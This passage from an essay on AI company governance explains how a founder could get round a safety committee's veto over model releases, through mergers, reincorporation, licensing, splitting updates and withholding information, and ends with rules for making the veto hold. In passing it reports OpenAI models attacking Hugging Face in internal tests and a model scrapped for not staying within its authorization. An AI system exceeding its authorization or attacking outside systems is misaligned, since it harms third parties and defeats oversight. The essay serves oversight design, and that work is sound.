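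Delaware also allows a merger, without a shareholder vote, in which the company becomes a subsidiary of a new holding company and its shareholders swap their shares for identical ones in the parent. Google did this in 2015 when it became part of Alphabet. The parent's certificate has to match the old one, so a veto would survive in the parent. But the models would stay in the subsidiary, whose directors the parent elects. The merger can also remove terms from the subsidiary's certificate that let one class of shares elect directors or give some directors extra votes. The founder's allies on the parent's board could then try to choose the subsidiary's safety committee.

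### Moving to another state

A Delaware company can convert into a Nevada or Texas company and keep the same staff, assets and customers. Section 266 of the Delaware Code requires a board resolution and approval by a majority of the outstanding voting shares, with at least 20 days' notice of the shareholder meeting. The converted company has a new founding document, and a friendly board could leave the veto out of it.

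For companies incorporated before August 1, 2022, section 266 applies a certificate's restrictions on mergers to conversions too, unless the certificate provides otherwise. If a company was incorporated on or after that date, its certificate has to mention conversions for the restrictions to cover them.

Reincorporating outside Delaware can weaken a veto even if the new governing documents copy it word for word, because Delaware's rules on controlling shareholders may no longer apply. TripAdvisor's directors saw presentations saying that Nevada law makes it relatively difficult to sue directors, officers and controllers. The board and a shareholder with a majority of the votes approved a move to Nevada, although minority shareholders voted overwhelmingly against it, according to Morris James (2025).

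The Court of Chancery let the move go ahead but held that the defendants would have to prove it was entirely fair. In *Maffei v. Palkon*, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in February 2025 and applied the lenient business judgment rule. Pinedo explains in *Exiting Delaware* (2025) that the court considered protection from future lawsuits too speculative to count as a special benefit, since nobody had identified an existing or imminent claim that the move would affect. Tripadvisor completed its conversion that April.

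The timing of a move therefore matters. According to Paul, Weiss, the stricter test may still apply when a company leaves to avoid pending or threatened litigation. A founder who moves the company a year before any dispute is probably safe, but one who proposes the move a week after the committee refuses a model, when the Class S holder has already threatened to sue, is in a much weaker position. People who want to protect a veto should object as soon as the company proposes to leave, even if the committee has never used it.

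A safety contract would survive a conversion better than a certificate clause would. Section 266 leaves a company's existing debts, liabilities and duties in place after it converts, so a charity could still enforce a contractual promise about releases.

### Handing the model to someone else

The model clause says that "the company" may not release a covered model. The founder could have the company license the model to a robotics business that the founder also owns. If that business offered the model to the public, the founder could argue that the company had not released it.

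Shareholders might not get a vote on the license. Section 271 (Delaware Code, *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*) requires one only when a company sells, leases or exchanges all or substantially all of its assets. Faegre Drinker (2022) explains that courts ask whether the assets are vital to the company's operations, and whether the deal is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. Licensing one model among several would probably not meet that test, especially if the company could keep using the model. Even if the law required a vote, the founder would win it.

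A transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary doesn't need a shareholder vote either, unless the certificate requires one. Nor does pledging the model to a lender as security for a loan. If the company then defaults, the lender can sell the model without the shareholders' approval. A certificate clause adopted since August 2023 that generally requires shareholders to approve sales doesn't cover this kind of sale unless it expressly says so.

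Shareholders could challenge the license as a conflict of interest unless disinterested directors had approved it. But the lawsuit would usually be about whether the company got a fair price, not whether the model was safe.

The table shows the votes that each route needs and the wording that would close it.

| Route | Votes needed | What the certificate should require |
|---|---|---|
| Merger into an empty company | A board majority, then a majority of all votes | The special shareholder's consent to any loss of the veto "by merger, consolidation or otherwise" |
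| Holding-company merger | A board majority | The same consent, naming this kind of merger, and a veto that covers every subsidiary |
| Move to another state | A board majority, then a majority of all votes | The same consent, naming conversions |
| Sale of nearly all assets | A board majority, then a majority of all votes | The committee's approval for any transfer of a covered model |
| License or transfer of one model | Usually none by shareholders | The same approval, and a signed promise by the recipient to obey the committee |
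| Pledge to a lender | None by shareholders | The same approval for the pledge and for any sale after a default |

The recipient's promise is important because a certificate binds only its own company. The example company's certificate can stop it from handing over a model, but can't restrict how the robotics business uses a model it already has.

### What counts as a release?

In June 2024 *The New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 without approval from the deployment safety board, a group from OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed risky releases. He said Microsoft had tried the unreleased model in its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed that small tests had included an early version.

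A veto that applies only when a company "releases" a model to "the public" could fail to cover such a test, both because a partner ran it and because only some users saw it. But a limited preview can also be the cautious choice, as when a company gives a model to a few dozen security firms before anyone else. If a committee needs a month to approve every small trial, the company may run fewer trials and make bigger launches.

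Internal use is a larger gap, because the committee reviews a model only when the company asks to launch it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, for example. A company can also use an unreleased model for months to write its own code, so a serious fault could spread through its systems before the committee receives a launch request.

Management could also avoid review by splitting a large update into smaller ones. Suppose the committee has to review an update only if it improves a model's score on a hacking test by 10% or more. Management could release five updates that each improve the score by 8%. The final version would score 47% higher than the one the committee approved, and the committee would have reviewed none of the updates.

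Who decides which models need review may matter more than any definition. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

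Murati testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had gone on to release the model without a review. David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, testified that a board couldn't accept this, if true, even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. Asked under oath whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied, "I do not think so," according to the German broadcaster DW.

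### What the committee doesn't know

Directors can't veto a launch they hear about afterward. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's nonprofit board when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, testified that the board learned of the launch from social media. She said she was used to the board not being informed about things, according to Daily Journal. Some definitions of a release might not have covered ChatGPT, even though it did more than any earlier product to bring AI to the public. OpenAI had presented it as a research preview, and it ran on a model from a series customers could already use.

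Another former director, Tasha McCauley, said the board came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She thought OpenAI's nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors, but only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

Delaware law gives directors a partial remedy. Under section 220(d), a director can inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position, and the Court of Chancery can enforce that right. This helps a director who already suspects a problem and has time to go to court. An outside panel has no right to inspect unless a contract provides one. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them, so they usually run little legal risk by accepting a reassuring summary.

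Employees often know about a problem first. Some OpenAI staff worried in emails that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). A committee that hears only from senior managers would depend on those managers to pass on complaints about their own decisions.

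Outside testers can help if they get enough access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If management decides what the testers may examine, the committee could get an accurate report that leaves out the most dangerous part of the model.

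### A launch that is already under way

Management can also make a refusal expensive before it asks for approval. Suppose the example company signs contracts promising customers a new model on June 1, with $300 million in penalties for late delivery, and gives the committee the test results on May 25. The members then have a week to read the evidence, and a refusal will cost the company $300 million on top of the lost sales.

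These commitments would also help the founder in court. If the founder replaced the committee on May 28, the penalties would be good evidence that the founder was trying to protect the company. The committee could reply that management had created the emergency, but it would be easier to prevent the problem by making every delivery promise conditional on approval.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

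The best-known clash between an AI company's board and its chief executive, at OpenAI in 2023, didn't involve a controlling shareholder. Sam Altman had no controlling stake, and investors couldn't vote on the nonprofit's directors. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president.

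OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Employees also stood to lose a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was set to return as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

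On one reading, formal power has little effect when staff and investors side with the chief executive. OpenAI's directors could have kept their seats, but they might have had no company left to oversee. Without votes, Altman got much the same result as the example company's founder could get with 52.6% of the votes. Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that even Murati, who testified that Altman had lied to her, backed his return because she believed the company might fall apart.

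The other reading is that the board handled the dismissal badly. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed it for OpenAI. According to the company's March 2024 summary, the directors acted within their discretion but moved quickly, and did not warn important stakeholders, carry out a full inquiry or let Altman respond. WilmerHale also concluded that the dismissal didn't arise from concerns about product safety. The board explained very little publicly, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and directors who wouldn't say what he had done.

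OpenAI's new board received that review, and its members had an interest in defending Altman's return, but the criticisms are still hard to dismiss. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, had weighed concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, long enough to prepare an explanation and line up a successor. Better preparation might have won over some of the staff, but it wouldn't have stopped Microsoft from offering them jobs or reduced the value of their shares.

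Blocking one model is also a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. Employees can disagree with the decision and still keep their leader, their jobs and most of the value of their stock. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of a new Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*), and the company survived. A committee is more likely to face a revolt if it blocks a product that the company's next funding round depends on.

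The 2023 crisis at OpenAI also affected later oversight. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She, Murati and McCauley all testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

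### What a veto needs in practice

A company that wanted its veto to work could adopt the following rules. The most important ones belong in the certificate or a contract.

1. **A broad trigger.** The veto covers any access by people outside the company, including partners' tests, and any internal use in which the model can act on outside systems. One committee member can approve a small preview within two days.
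2. **Control over the definition.** The committee decides in writing whether a model needs review. It compares each update with the last version it approved, not with the last version the company released.
3. **Direct information.** Members can see test results and incident reports when staff file them. Any employee can contact the committee without telling a manager, and the company may not punish anyone for doing so.
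4. **Its own testers.** The committee has a fixed budget, chooses its own experts and decides what they examine. Management can't cut the budget during a review.
5. **Enough time.** The committee has at least 30 days after it receives the full results. The company may not announce a launch date before the committee decides.
6. **Conditional promises.** Every contract to deliver a covered model allows the company to delay or cancel without penalty if the committee refuses.
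7. **A technical lock.** The company's systems won't make a covered model available until two committee members enter their own codes. Engineers could probably get around this, but they would have to do so knowingly and would leave evidence.
8. **A plan for a fight.** The committee has its own lawyer and someone who can speak for it in public. It explains to employees in advance what would lead it to refuse a model, and it gives them its reasons on the day it refuses one.
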